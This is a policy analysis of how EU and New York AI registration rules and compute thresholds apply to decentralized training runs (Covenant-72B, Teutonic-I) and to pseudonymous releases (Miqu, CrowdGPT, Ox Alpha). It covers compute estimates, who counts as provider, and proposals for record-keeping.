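In an average round, the validator discarded updates from 7.5 of 24.4 peers. The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer then throws away, so by analogy the discarded updates should count too. That would raise the total from 4.8 × 10^23 to about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and an estimate that left them out would be about 31% too low, just outside the permitted error. But some of those peers may have used almost no compute because they copied others instead of training, and Covenant AI can't easily tell whether they did.

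Similarly, Covenant AI can state which text it assigned to each peer, but it can't be sure what each peer trained on. Gauntlet tests only whether the assigned text seems to have had the expected effect, so a peer that mixed in other text might pass. Covenant AI would therefore need to be careful in wording a registry entry on data provenance, such as McKernon and colleagues want. It also couldn't list the hardware, because it set a minimum but didn't inspect the machines.

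A peer knows what chips it used and for how long. It could also estimate the run's total computation from the public record. Anyone else could do the same, so a regulator would gain little by asking a peer for the total.

An authority could contact Covenant AI's leaders and probably get its Hugging Face account closed. It would have more trouble fining the group if it doesn't know where the group or its assets are. The TAO Daily, a news site about Bittensor, mentions a briefing that Covenant AI streamed from Nairobi in March 2026, which suggests that at least part of the team works outside the EU and the United States.

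An authority would probably have to find a peer through whoever sold or rented the peer its chips, and that seller might know its customer without knowing about the model. Shutting down one peer would achieve little, because Covenant AI set the rewards so that there were always a few more peers than places, and the next in line took over as soon as one dropped out.

Covenant AI launched the run on September 12, 2025, with a 72-billion-parameter design and a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens. Anyone could have calculated on the first day that this plan implied 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the planned compute had been 20 times larger, the filing duty in Article 52 would have applied before training began. A peer that joined in the third month and left in the fourth had no comparable point at which to file. Even a peer whose updates the validator used in every round would have contributed only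 about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

Permissionless training did not by itself leave the model without a registrant. It made some of the registrant's answers less certain and left everyone else involved out of a regulator's reach. Holding Covenant AI responsible for the whole model seems reasonable, given how much it decided. It also had a financial stake through subnet tokens, so it would have had trouble arguing that it released the model outside any commercial activity.

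### Covenant AI leaves the network

On April 9, 2026, about a month after the technical report, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports the reasons Dare gave. Three people hold the keys needed to upgrade the network, and Dare said one of Bittensor's founders, Jacob Steeves, effectively controlled all three. Dare also accused Steeves of cutting off the newly issued tokens that paid for work on Covenant AI's subnets, taking away the team's control of its chat channels, shutting down its subnet infrastructure, and selling tokens to pressure the team.

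Steeves replied the next day, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) recounts. Steeves denied having any power to suspend the payments, and said the token sales came to less than 1% of what Steeves had invested in Dare's teams. Steeves admitted to stopping Dare temporarily from deleting posts, but did not answer the broader charge about who controls the upgrades. Gaspar writes that Steeves "dispelled" many of the allegations, which goes too far given that silence. (Gaspar also owns a Bittensor data service and discloses that he benefits from interest in the network.)

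The dispute matters for registration because it suggests another possible registrant. If Dare is right, one person could cut off the payments that kept the peers working, and a regulator might find that person more useful to talk to than any peer. Steeves and Bittensor still wouldn't be the provider of Covenant-72B, because their role was closer to a landlord's and they didn't design the model or release it under their name.

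Covenant AI sold all its subnet tokens, and their prices fell by as much as 40% almost at once. But Covenant AI's software was open source, so others could continue its work. By May, according to Gaspar, people on Subnet 3 had started training a model with 1 billion parameters. The TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* credits Steeves with the rebuild, which replaced Covenant AI's method with a contest between competing models. A later model from the subnet, *Teutonic-I 10B*, appeared under a different publisher's name, dendriteholdings. MEXC's *Bittensor Co-Founder Apologizes as Covenant AI Exit Sends $TAO Crashing* (2026), a news item on a crypto exchange's website, reports that people were also reviving Covenant AI's other two subnets.

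### Who would have had to update a filing

If Covenant AI had registered before it left Bittensor, leaving would not have changed its answers on New York's form or affected an EU notification. Covenant-72B was finished, and Covenant AI remained its provider. Whoever trained the next model on Subnet 3 would have needed a new filing. The law works reasonably well in this case, if only because Covenant AI left after the run ended.

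The provider would have been much harder to identify if Covenant AI had left during training. The peers could have finished the model without it, because it published intermediate weights during the run, the software was public, and they didn't depend on it for their chips. The Commission's guide for modified models, under which somebody becomes a provider by adding more than a third of the original compute, would then give odd results. If Covenant AI had left before the run was 75% complete, whoever organized the rest would have become a provider. If it had left at 80%, the remainder would have been only a quarter of the compute already used, so the people who finished the model would not have been its provider, and Covenant AI would have been responsible for an unfinished version. The Commission could avoid this by treating the whole run as one development, but it would still need to find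 somebody who had coordinated the last part.

Steeves wants to make such handovers routine. Under a proposal announced on the night of the exit, a subnet would belong to whoever commits enough tokens to it for long enough, and token holders could shift their support to "another team, or agent". Steeves also predicted subnets that "run headless". A regulator that registered the owner of each subnet would have to track token holdings, and a headless subnet might have no owner to register. The proposal was meant to protect investors from another sudden exit, and it may do that, but it would also allow the coordinator to change without anyone signing anything.

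### How soon a run could reach the thresholds

Covenant-72B used about one-twentieth of the compute that triggers notification in the EU (10^25 FLOP) and about one two-hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP in New York's definition of a frontier model. How long decentralized runs stay below these thresholds depends on how fast they grow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year.

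Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If training runs grow by a factor of g each year, they would reach L FLOP after t = ln(L / (4.8 × 10^23)) / ln(g) years. At 20-fold annual growth, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in 1.01 years. The table counts from March 2026 and also includes two slower growth rates.

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Reaches 10^25 FLOP | Reaches 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
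| 20-fold | Epoch AI's trend since 2020 | spring 2027 | end of 2027 |
| 5-fold | the step from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B | early 2028 | mid-2029 |
| 2.5-fold | growth in the computing power of AI chips sold | mid-2029 | around the start of 2032 |

The top row's growth rate of 20-fold a year is probably too high. Early projects were tiny, which raises the long-run rate, and growth has since slowed. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much training compute as INTELLECT-1 did about 15 months earlier, which is growth of roughly 5-fold a year. The 20-fold trend implies a run of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2026, but in the spring Subnet 3 went back to models of around 1 billion parameters.

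Chip supply also limits how fast decentralized runs can grow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. For decentralized runs to grow 20-fold a year, their share of those chips would have to rise about eightfold annually, unless the runs also got much longer.

Covenant-72B's 6,190 rounds, at about 21 minutes each, add up to 91 days. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in the same time would take about 350 peers of the same kind, with some 2,800 chips, but Covenant AI's method accepted updates from at most 20 peers per round. The group was working on raising the number of participants and lowering the hardware requirement when it published *Checkpoint-One*. The peers also have to be paid, and a network that pays in tokens can offer less whenever the price drops. Bittensor's main token lost 15% of its value within two hours of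 Covenant AI's announcement.

Large networks waste some compute too. Epoch AI cites research on DiLoCo in which going from one node to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that relationship holds for larger networks, a run on 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a data center to get equal results, though nobody has tested this at that scale. A decentralized run would therefore reach a registration threshold based on compute with a weaker model than a company's, making the rule somewhat stricter on collectives than on companies.

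There are also reasons to expect growth to continue. At its peak, the volunteer protein-simulation project folding@home had 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, around 40 times Covenant-72B's average, and 100 days at that rate would yield about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Much of that came from home computers, though, which can't hold a model of this size unless the software splits it between them. Epoch AI thinks this splitting can probably be made to work at large scale. It also estimates that the equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, enough to build a data center for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Overall, it thinks rapid growth could last another three to six years, but that decentralized projects are unlikely to catch up with the leading companies this decade.

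A project could also pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by training for longer. About 90 peers like Covenant AI's would pass it in a year, which is less than four times the number that submitted updates in an average round. A first decentralized run above the threshold seems more likely in 2028 or 2029 than in 2027, though a single rich backer could bring the date forward.

### Thresholds when the best models need less compute

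The 10^26 threshold may matter less by then, because strong models no longer need that much compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on December 4 that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. McCandlish attributes much of the recent capability progress to better algorithms, not only to more compute.

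Most of those models would therefore not count as frontier models in New York. Anthropic would very likely still have to file, because a single model above the threshold makes its developer a frontier developer and the company's revenue is far above $500 million. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. New York's registration duty attaches to the developer, so it depends much less on where the threshold is than a duty that attaches to each model, as in the EU.

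IT之家 reports that McCandlish said a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

If New York adopted that figure, a decentralized run would reach the threshold about nine months sooner at 20-fold annual growth, or 17 months sooner at 5-fold. But it still wouldn't have to register unless the legislature also changed the revenue test. The EU threshold is already 10^25, and a lower one would soon cover projects such as Marin.

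A collective with 10^25 FLOP would not necessarily match a Claude model trained with the same amount, because AI companies keep many of their best methods secret. Covenant-72B needed nearly as much compute as K2 to get similar results. Collectives gain efficiency when somebody publishes these methods or rediscovers them. They can then train a stronger model on the same donated chips, and a count of operations doesn't measure the improvement.

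McCandlish also wants regulators to look at what a model can do. This helps with open-weight models because an authority can download the weights and run the tests without the developer's help. But it can't do so until the weights are public, and by then it is too late to ask for a filing before release.

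## Teutonic-I: a model built by a chain of independent competitors

Teutonic-I 10B is a language model produced through a contest on Bittensor's Subnet 3, which Covenant AI had left in April 2026. Each competitor separately downloaded the best version so far, trained it further by any method and submitted the result. If the new version was measurably better, it became the "king", and the next competitors started from it. The organizers are fairly easy to identify, but they don't know how much computing power or what data went into the model.

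The contest ran for 70 days, from June 2 to August 10. Dendriteholdings counts 2,163 duels between a king and a challenger in the model card, the description that accompanies the weights, and challengers won 203 of them. The released version is the 191st king, from August 1. Dendriteholdings calls it the best in the card but doesn't explain why the 12 later winners were worse, though each had beaten its predecessor. One possible reason is that the mixture of test text changed during the contest.

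### How a challenger won

Each duel compared how well the two models predicted text:

1. An algorithm picked passages of 2,048 tokens from a pool of more than four trillion, using a digital fingerprint of the blockchain block in which the challenger's entry appeared. Both models got the same passages.
2. For each passage, the evaluator calculated each model's loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction.
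3. It subtracted the challenger's loss from the king's. For passage i, the improvement was dᵢ = Lᵢ(king) − Lᵢ(challenger).
4. It drew a random sample of these improvements, with repeats allowed, and averaged them. It did this 10,000 times, a method called bootstrapping.
5. It took a value near the bottom of the 10,000 averages, at a significance level of 0.001. The challenger won only if this value was above 0.0015.

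Some passages are harder than others for any model, and comparing the two models passage by passage removes most of that variation. The test was also strict enough that, even if every challenger had been better by exactly the required 0.0015, challengers would have won only about two of the 2,163 duels by chance.

The test measured only the result. Steeves, the Bittensor co-founder who designed the contest, wanted to let competitors use any hardware and training method, according to the TAO Daily. In the version that ran in April, the reigning king received all the tokens the subnet paid out.

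Teutonic-I has 8.6 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as Covenant-72B, but it beats Covenant-72B on 10 of the 11 benchmarks that dendriteholdings lists. Its average score is 62.3%, against 57.6% for Covenant-72B. It scores 75.3% against 67.1% on MMLU and 39.4% against 20.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and trails only on HellaSwag (79.4% against 80.6%). According to the model card, nobody can yet reconstruct the comparison exactly from the published files, because the prompts, test settings and dataset versions are missing.

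### Filling in a registration form

No law discussed so far required anyone to register Teutonic-I. By the rule of thumb, a model of this size would need about 194 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, some 175 times as many as Covenant-72B processed. The table shows a hypothetical registration form filled in for the model, with fields from the EU notification, New York's disclosure statement and the fuller registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed.

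| Field | Answer for Teutonic-I | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | four named authors and the account dendriteholdings | the organizers |
| Business address and owners | no public information | the organizers, if there is a company |
| Competitors | account names | probably nobody knows them all |
| License | Apache 2.0, which allows free use and modification | everyone |
| Size and architecture | 8.6 billion parameters in 32 layers | anyone with the weights |
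| Starting model | undisclosed | the organizers |
| Total training compute | unknown | nobody |
| Training data | unknown | nobody, beyond each competitor's own share |
| Hardware | unknown | nobody, beyond each competitor's own share |
| Test data | 12 datasets, without their names | the organizers |
| Benchmarks | 11 scores, with incomplete methods | the organizers |
| Safety training | none documented | each competitor, for their own share |
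| Monitoring after release | none described | the organizers |

Even the model's name could cause confusion, because a 1-billion-parameter model from the same subnet was also called Teutonic-I, as TAO Daily's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days* shows. An authority would also have trouble testing the model itself, because the release lacks the tokenizer, the component that turns text into tokens.

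The competitors' entries contain little that would help with registration. A typical one from July, Hippius' *teutonic-5fuv4371ok-auto92* (2026), consists of ten files in an online repository under an account called "trainingbot", with no description and no record of data or compute. The name of another entry, Hippius' *teutonic hotkey14*, suggests that one person may have used many account keys, so the 203 wins could belong to far fewer than 203 people.

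The starting model matters because the European Commission counts the compute behind any weights that a model inherits. The July entry includes code files for Qwen3.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. CortexLM describes its *Teutonic 1 Chat Preview*, a chat model that shares the Teutonic name, as continuing Qwen3.5's architecture. Neither fact proves that Teutonic-I started from Alibaba's weights. But if it started from a model of its own size trained on 36 trillion tokens, a figure in two of the Commission's examples, it would have inherited about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the compute of Covenant-72B.

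### Missing knowledge and missing identity

An authority could write to Steeves, Krzysztof Warchoł, Hubert Korzeniewski and Antoni Bombała, who wrote the contest's technical report. They should be able to explain the test, name the 12 datasets and identify the starting model. They couldn't state the total compute, because competitors didn't have to report theirs.

An anonymous developer who trains a model alone has the opposite problem, and would leave only the name blank on a registration form. An authority can look for a hidden developer, and a court can order a known one to hand over records, but neither can recover records that nobody kept.

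An outsider could estimate the compute used for Covenant-72B from its published plan, but can't do the same for Teutonic-I because the number of training tokens is unknown. The blockchain shows when an entry arrived, but not how long its owner had trained it or on what. The authority could ask all the winners, but it would have to find them first, and some may have kept no logs.

It would also have to decide whether to count the training of the 1,960 challengers that lost. Most were probably failed experiments, which the Commission leaves out. But if a competitor improved a losing version and then won with it, the earlier training contributed to the model and should count.

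Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, expects a similar problem with models that keep learning after release. Control would pass to users who know much less about the model than its developer does. In the Teutonic contest, knowledge of the training was spread among the competitors from the start.

### Whether the organizers are the provider

The EU's definition of a provider also covers somebody who has others develop a model, which describes the organizers fairly well. They set the architecture and the test, the contest paid competitors for improvements, and the released model carries the contest's name. The Commission's usual preference for treating a project's coordinator as the provider also supports this reading.

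The model's name may also affect who counts as its provider. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that anyone who puts their own brand on a general-purpose model should count as its provider, by analogy with the AI Act's rule for high-risk systems. They would exempt a made-up name that doesn't suggest whoever uses it had a stake in developing the model. That exemption probably wouldn't apply to "Teutonic", even if the name is made up, because it is also the name of the contest that produced the model.

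It is less clear who controls the dendriteholdings account. In a note, another Hugging Face user, dora7, directs readers to the same account to download the starting model for a contest on a different Bittensor subnet. CortexLM credits a "Dendrite training stack" for its chat model. Both suggest that the account belongs to an organizer rather than a competitor who uploaded the winning weights, but neither identifies a legal person.

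The four authors could reply that they wrote the rules and a report but didn't train the model. The competitors chose the data and methods and put their own versions online. Writing a report about a model isn't the same as placing it on the market, and if somebody else owns the account, the authors may not have published the weights. It would also seem harsh to hold them responsible for training data they never saw.

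Still, the case for treating the organizers as the provider is stronger. In an ordinary prize competition, the winning entry is a finished work that belongs to the winner. Here each winning version became the base for the next round, and the organizers released the result as the contest's model. They also chose not to ask how competitors had trained their versions. If the four authors and the owner of the account turn out to be different people, the Commission would have to work out which of them made these decisions.

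### Adding 10% at a time

If the organizers are not the provider, a competitor might be, but under the Commission's guidance only if its modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose the starting model took C₀ = 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as Covenant-72B, and each winner adds 10% of that. After n wins, the total is:

C(n) = C₀ × (1 + 0.1n)

In this example, the competitors have added 20.3 times the original compute after 203 wins. The total is 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, but every winner is far below the one-third threshold. The total passes 10^25 FLOP with the 191st win (dendriteholdings also released version 191, but this is a coincidence). The winner of that round has contributed about 0.5% of the total.

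The shares are even smaller when each winner is compared with the previous king instead of the starting model, with the last winner adding less than 0.5%. If each winner added 10% of the running total, 15 wins would be enough to quadruple the compute, and still none of the competitors would be a provider.

One competitor might win four times and add 40% altogether. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, notes that the guidelines don't settle whether successive modifications by the same party count together, and advises companies to keep track of them. Even if they do, an authority would need to know that the same person submitted all four entries.

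If a competitor can't find out or estimate the original compute, the fallback cutoff for a model without systemic risk is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. Each winner in the example adds 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above that cutoff. All 203 winners would therefore become providers if the organizers kept the starting compute secret and nobody could estimate it, but none would if the organizers published it.

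For Teutonic-I, reaching the lower cutoff would take training on about 650 billion tokens. A new king appeared about every eight hours on average, and training on that much text in eight hours would take more than 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed. Competitors could train for longer, but they risked falling behind a newer king, so probably few if any winners reached the cutoff. Even a winner above the cutoff would only have had to document their own modification.

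### What the EU's other rules would change

The Commission's rule on cumulative compute counts inherited compute, so the model in the example is above the notification threshold, however many people shared the work. But the rule doesn't determine who must notify the Commission.

Hacker and Holweg explain that under an April 2025 draft of the guidelines, somebody who modified a model would also have become a provider if the modification first brought the model's total compute above 10^25 FLOP. They welcomed this as a way to stop developers from avoiding the rules by splitting the work. The 191st winner in the example would have had to file under this test, but the final guidelines don't include it.

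Bringing it back would help somewhat, but it would put the whole duty on a person who had done 0.5% of the work. That person could comply only if somebody had kept a running total.

A more promising rule is that the Commission treats all later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the one-third test applies only to downstream actors. If the competitors were working on the organizers' behalf, the organizers would be responsible for the entire chain and would have to notify the Commission once they knew total training compute would pass 10^25 FLOP.

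Whether the competitors were doing so is debatable. They took no instructions on how to train, and they held their own copies of the weights, control over which the Commission considers an important factor. But the contest paid them to improve a particular model, and a version could become official only by passing the contest's test. The broader reading is reasonable because the organizers set the task and released the result, but they would then have to report a figure they don't have. The EU's 30% margin of error doesn't help if they have nothing to base an estimate on.

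### Records as a condition of entry

The organizers could have avoided this by asking every competitor for a short record with each entry:

- the version they started from;
- the chips they used, for how long, and an estimate of the compute;
- the datasets and the number of tokens, including any synthetic data they generated and discarded;
- any other model whose weights they merged into theirs.

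They would need this from everyone, because they can't know in advance who will win. The total for the released model would then be the starting compute plus the compute used for each winning version.

Other contests already require more from competitors. LNQ2023's *Rules* required the top five entrants in each track of the scientific challenge to submit a technical report and their training code to qualify for prizes. PRISM's *Submission Format* goes further, with competitors submitting code while the organizers fix the dataset and set resource limits. That approach would make a filing much easier, but competitors would lose the freedom Steeves wanted them to have in choosing data.

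Competitors could lie in their records. *Quasar-230k — audit mirror*, posted by an anonymous uploader, alleges that in a different project, the company SILX AI presented another developer's weights, slightly disguised, as the product of its own long training run. If so, a compute log for that run would have been worthless.

Spot checks could catch some false records. *Bittensor Subnet 47* describes a contest in which competitors commit to 10,000 rows of records before they know which 320 the validators will check. If 1% of the rows were false, the chance of catching at least one would be about 1 − 0.99^320, or 96%. Training logs are harder to check than short tasks. A technique called "proof of learning" repeats part of the training to see whether it gives the recorded result, but *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) notes that existing versions assume everyone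 follows a prescribed training method. A contest could instead let each competitor declare its own method, and validators could check the training against that.

Competitors would have good reason to object to publishing their records, because a clever choice of data may win them the next duel. The organizers could keep the records sealed for a while. Another contest, Macrocosmos' *rl tron competition*, makes competitors' code public two days after evaluation. Some people would still stay away because of the extra work.

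Organizers should withhold tokens until a competitor submits an acceptable record, rather than add a reporting requirement to the license. Orrick suggests that developers use contracts to make anyone who modifies their model report the changes, but warns that extra license terms could make an open model lose its exemptions under the AI Act. Withholding tokens works even if the competitor is known only by an account name, so the organizers could collect most of the missing information without asking for anyone's identity.

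It is too late to do this for Teutonic-I, but it could be done for the next model. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a 110-billion-parameter successor that begins with random weights. Its starting compute is zero, so the organizers could keep a complete total if they collected records from the first duel onward.

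## Miqu and CrowdGPT: models released under a pseudonym

A model can appear without its developer's legal name for different reasons. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted miqu-1-70b online, and it turned out to be made by the French company Mistral. CrowdGPT, a volunteer training project, belongs to someone who has given only the name "Vxtzq". In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai offered a model under the name "Ox Alpha" and acknowledged it as its own six days later.

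Registration could work almost normally for Mistral and Z.ai, because each is a company with an address that trained its model and knows how it did so. CrowdGPT is harder to register because only Vxtzq can decide to come forward.

### Miqu: a company's model, released by a stranger

Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a 70-billion-parameter language model to Hugging Face (Gao, 2024, *Where does Miqu come from?*). On the same day, an anonymous user posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, according to the news site The Decoder. In most of the tests people then ran, the model did at least as well as Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model at the time. On one benchmark, only OpenAI's GPT-4 beat it.

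People soon suspected Mistral, partly because the model expected prompts in Mistral's format. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms ‘leak’ of new open source AI model* describes two theories, that Mistral had leaked the model itself as a stunt or that an employee or customer had leaked it without permission. On January 31, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak in a post on X (reproduced in TechBriefly, 2024) and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The leaked copy was quantized, meaning its weights had been rounded to save space, and it carried a watermark. A watermark unique to each customer would have made the source easy to find, but Mensch didn't confirm that this one was unique.

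The model was already old. Mistral had made it by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that the company had something to offer its first customers. In a longer excerpt from his post, copied by the forum user A_A, Mensch adds that pretraining ended the day Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023.

Mistral could have answered nearly every question on a registration form. Its *Legal notice* gives its company number, Paris address and email address. Because Mistral trained the model, it should have the records, and it could have filed before training began. Miqu Dev, who uploaded the model, may have known nothing about the training and would have left the form nearly empty. The EU's definition of a provider wouldn't cover Miqu Dev anyway, since Miqu Dev neither developed the model nor had somebody else develop it.

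The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply in January 2024. Even if they had, Mistral might not have counted as the provider, because it had modified Meta's model. The Commission's cutoff for treating a modifier as a provider is a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 2, that is about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or training on 670 billion tokens. Mensch gave no figure for the retraining. To reach the notification threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Mistral would have needed to train on about 22 trillion tokens, which it almost certainly did not.

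For three days, though, an authority could not have told whether miqu was a new model or a leaked copy of one it already had on file. A register that stored digital fingerprints of model files wouldn't have helped, because quantizing a model changes its files and therefore their fingerprints. The authority would have had to compare how the models behaved, or ask developers to look for their own watermarks.

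Knowing who developed the model would not have undone its release either. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the uploader's page, users argued over whether Hugging Face should take the model down. One pointed out that Mistral did not seem to care and that people already had the files.

### CrowdGPT: a developer with only a lasting pseudonym

CrowdGPT asks volunteers to train a shared language model on their own computers. Its model card, *Crowd-v1* (2026), lists "Vxtzq" as the only author. The GitHub account that holds the code has the same name. The card mentions no company or country.

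As of December 2026, the project has no results. The published weights are random numbers that volunteers' software downloads as a common starting point. According to the model card, the model can't yet write coherent text. Hugging Face counted 712 downloads in a month.

The card gives two sizes for the model, about 502 million parameters and exactly 657,787,392. Anyone can work out which is right from the published design:

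- The table of tokens has 151,669 × 1,536 = 232,963,584 parameters.
- Each of the 24 layers has 5,898,240 parameters for attention and 11,796,480 for the rest of its processing, which makes 424,673,280 in all.
- Small scaling factors (normalization) add 150,528.

The sum is 657,787,392. The same design with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the size OpenAI used for GPT-2, would give the smaller figure, so Vxtzq probably switched vocabularies and forgot to update the text. Outsiders can correct a mistake like this without knowing the developer's identity.

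No current law would require Vxtzq to register a model this small. The model would need about 25 trillion training tokens to reach even 10^23 FLOP, the EU's guide figure for a general-purpose model. If 1,000 home computers each performed 20 trillion useful operations per second around the clock, they would reach 10^23 FLOP in about two months and 10^25 FLOP in 16 years.

If a duty to register did apply, Vxtzq would be the natural registrant, because Vxtzq designed the model and coordinates the training, and could describe the architecture precisely. Vxtzq could state the total compute only if the software counts what volunteers process. The model card gives no target for the number of tokens, so there is no planned total to report before training starts. It doesn't describe the training data either.

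An authority could message Vxtzq through GitHub or Hugging Face, but it couldn't collect a fine without knowing who runs the account. A court order might reveal that, because GitHub, Hugging Face and the company that registered the project's web address may hold an email address, a payment record or a log of connections. But a careful person can leave false or useless details with all three. A court order also takes time and money, which an authority is unlikely to spend on a model with only 658 million parameters.

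### Ox Alpha and other code names

Companies that hide their names usually do it for publicity. OpenRouter, an online marketplace that forwards users' requests to many companies' models, has long let developers test their models anonymously, according to *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia have done so. Chinese companies started doing this in 2026 because many foreign developers had heard of them but never tried their models. A free anonymous model attracts more curiosity than a launch by an unfamiliar company.

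| Code name | First appeared in 2026 | Company behind it | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | February | Z.ai | early version of GLM-5 |
| Hunter Alpha | March 11 | Xiaomi | test build of MiMo-V2-Pro |
| HappyHorse | April | Alibaba | video model |
| Elephant Alpha | April | Ant Group | Ling-2.6-flash |
| Ox Alpha | August 20 | Z.ai | preview of GLM-5.3-Flash |

HappyHorse topped a video leaderboard before Alibaba claimed the model, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Unveils HappyHorse After AI Model Tops Video Rankings Under Alias* (2026). Hunter Alpha was released without a developer's name, and many people took it for the next model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. Reuters' *Mystery AI Model Was Xiaomi's, Not DeepSeek's* (2026) reports that Xiaomi claimed it a week later and that the company's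 shares rose by as much as 5.8%.

Ox Alpha was free, but its unnamed provider kept every prompt, according to *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026). Developers studied the model's tokenizer and error messages for clues about who had made it. *Хто стоїть за новою ШІ «стелс-моделлю» Ox Alpha* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes how guesses went back and forth between Z.ai and Microsoft. Z.ai confirmed on August 26 that the model was its own, according to *Z.ai Confirms Ox Alpha as Its GLM-5.3-Flash Model* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

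Z.ai was a company that knew how it had trained the model and chose the date of the preview, so it could have registered the model. Whether a Western authority could penalize a company in China for not doing so is a separate problem. OpenRouter presumably knew whose servers it was sending requests to, but it would still make a poor registrant. AI前线's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭* reports that OpenRouter told users of Union Alpha, another code-named model from September, that it only routed requests and was neither the developer nor the owner.

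A company might make two arguments that the AI Act doesn't apply during such a preview, but neither is convincing. The first is that a provider has to market the model "under its own name or trademark", and a code name is arguably neither. On that reading, any company could escape the Act by leaving its name off the model. The second is that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as the European Commission notes. But it is hard to call a model a prototype that isn't on the market yet when anyone can use it for production work.

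The notification under Article 52 would probably fall due months before a preview. The Commission could know whose model it was before the public did, so the company could comply and still release the preview under a pseudonym. This would be harder under New York's law, because the transparency report on the developer's own website would reveal whose model it was, unless the state accepted that a preview was only a test.

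Outsiders can learn less about code-named models than about miqu or Crowd-v1. The weights of code-named models stay on the company's servers, and Union Alpha's listing gave neither the number of parameters nor the training method. An authority that wanted to know whether such a model had crossed a threshold would have to ask the developer.

### Is a free upload a commercial activity?

Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a model is on the EU market only if somebody supplies it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity". This can include supplying it free of charge.

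The Commission's Blue Guide describes commercial activity as supplying products in a business-related context. It recommends judging each case by how regularly the supplier provides products, what the products are like and what the supplier intends. Occasional supplies by hobbyists should in principle not count as commercial activity.

Z.ai's free preview was plainly commercial, since the company was collecting prompts and seeking customers. Mistral had supplied its model to early customers, so it had arguably placed the model on the market before the leak. Vxtzq is harder to classify. CrowdGPT's website and planned releases suggest regular supply, but there is no sign of income, so it looks like a hobby. Selling access to the finished model, or a crypto token tied to it, would change that.

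Somebody who trains a model alone, uploads it once anonymously and earns nothing probably doesn't meet the condition. The model would then never have been placed on the market in the legal sense, and nobody would have to notify the Commission, even if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive similarly exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

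It is a little hard to believe that a hobbyist would train a model at that scale. Going by the Commission's example for Nvidia's H100 chips, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.7 million chip-hours, or $11 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Somebody who spends that much and gives away the result may well have a business reason, such as hurting a competitor or attracting investors later. But the Commission would need evidence of that reason, and a supplier's intentions are very hard to establish when nobody knows who the supplier is. Anonymity therefore hides whether the duty applied, as well as who owed it.

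The EU could drop the condition for models above the threshold. That would close the legal gap, but it would also put the duty on academics and volunteers who release large models for free, and it would not help regulators find developers who use pseudonyms.

### The case for leaving anonymous release lawful

Some people think anonymous developers should be free to stay anonymous. In the United States they can point to *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Ohio had fined Margaret McIntyre for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, and the Supreme Court struck down the law she was fined under. It held that an author's decision to remain anonymous is part of the freedom of speech.

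Whether that protects software depends on whether code is speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued over export rules that required a license to publish encryption code online. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that source code was protected speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the court could rule again. Another appeals court also held that source code was protected speech in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

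Protection for code has limits, however. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did. Model weights seem easier to restrict under this reasoning than source code, because programmers read each other's code to learn how something works, while nobody reads billions of weights and people download them mainly to run them. The free speech argument is therefore much stronger for CrowdGPT's published code than for any weights the volunteers produce.

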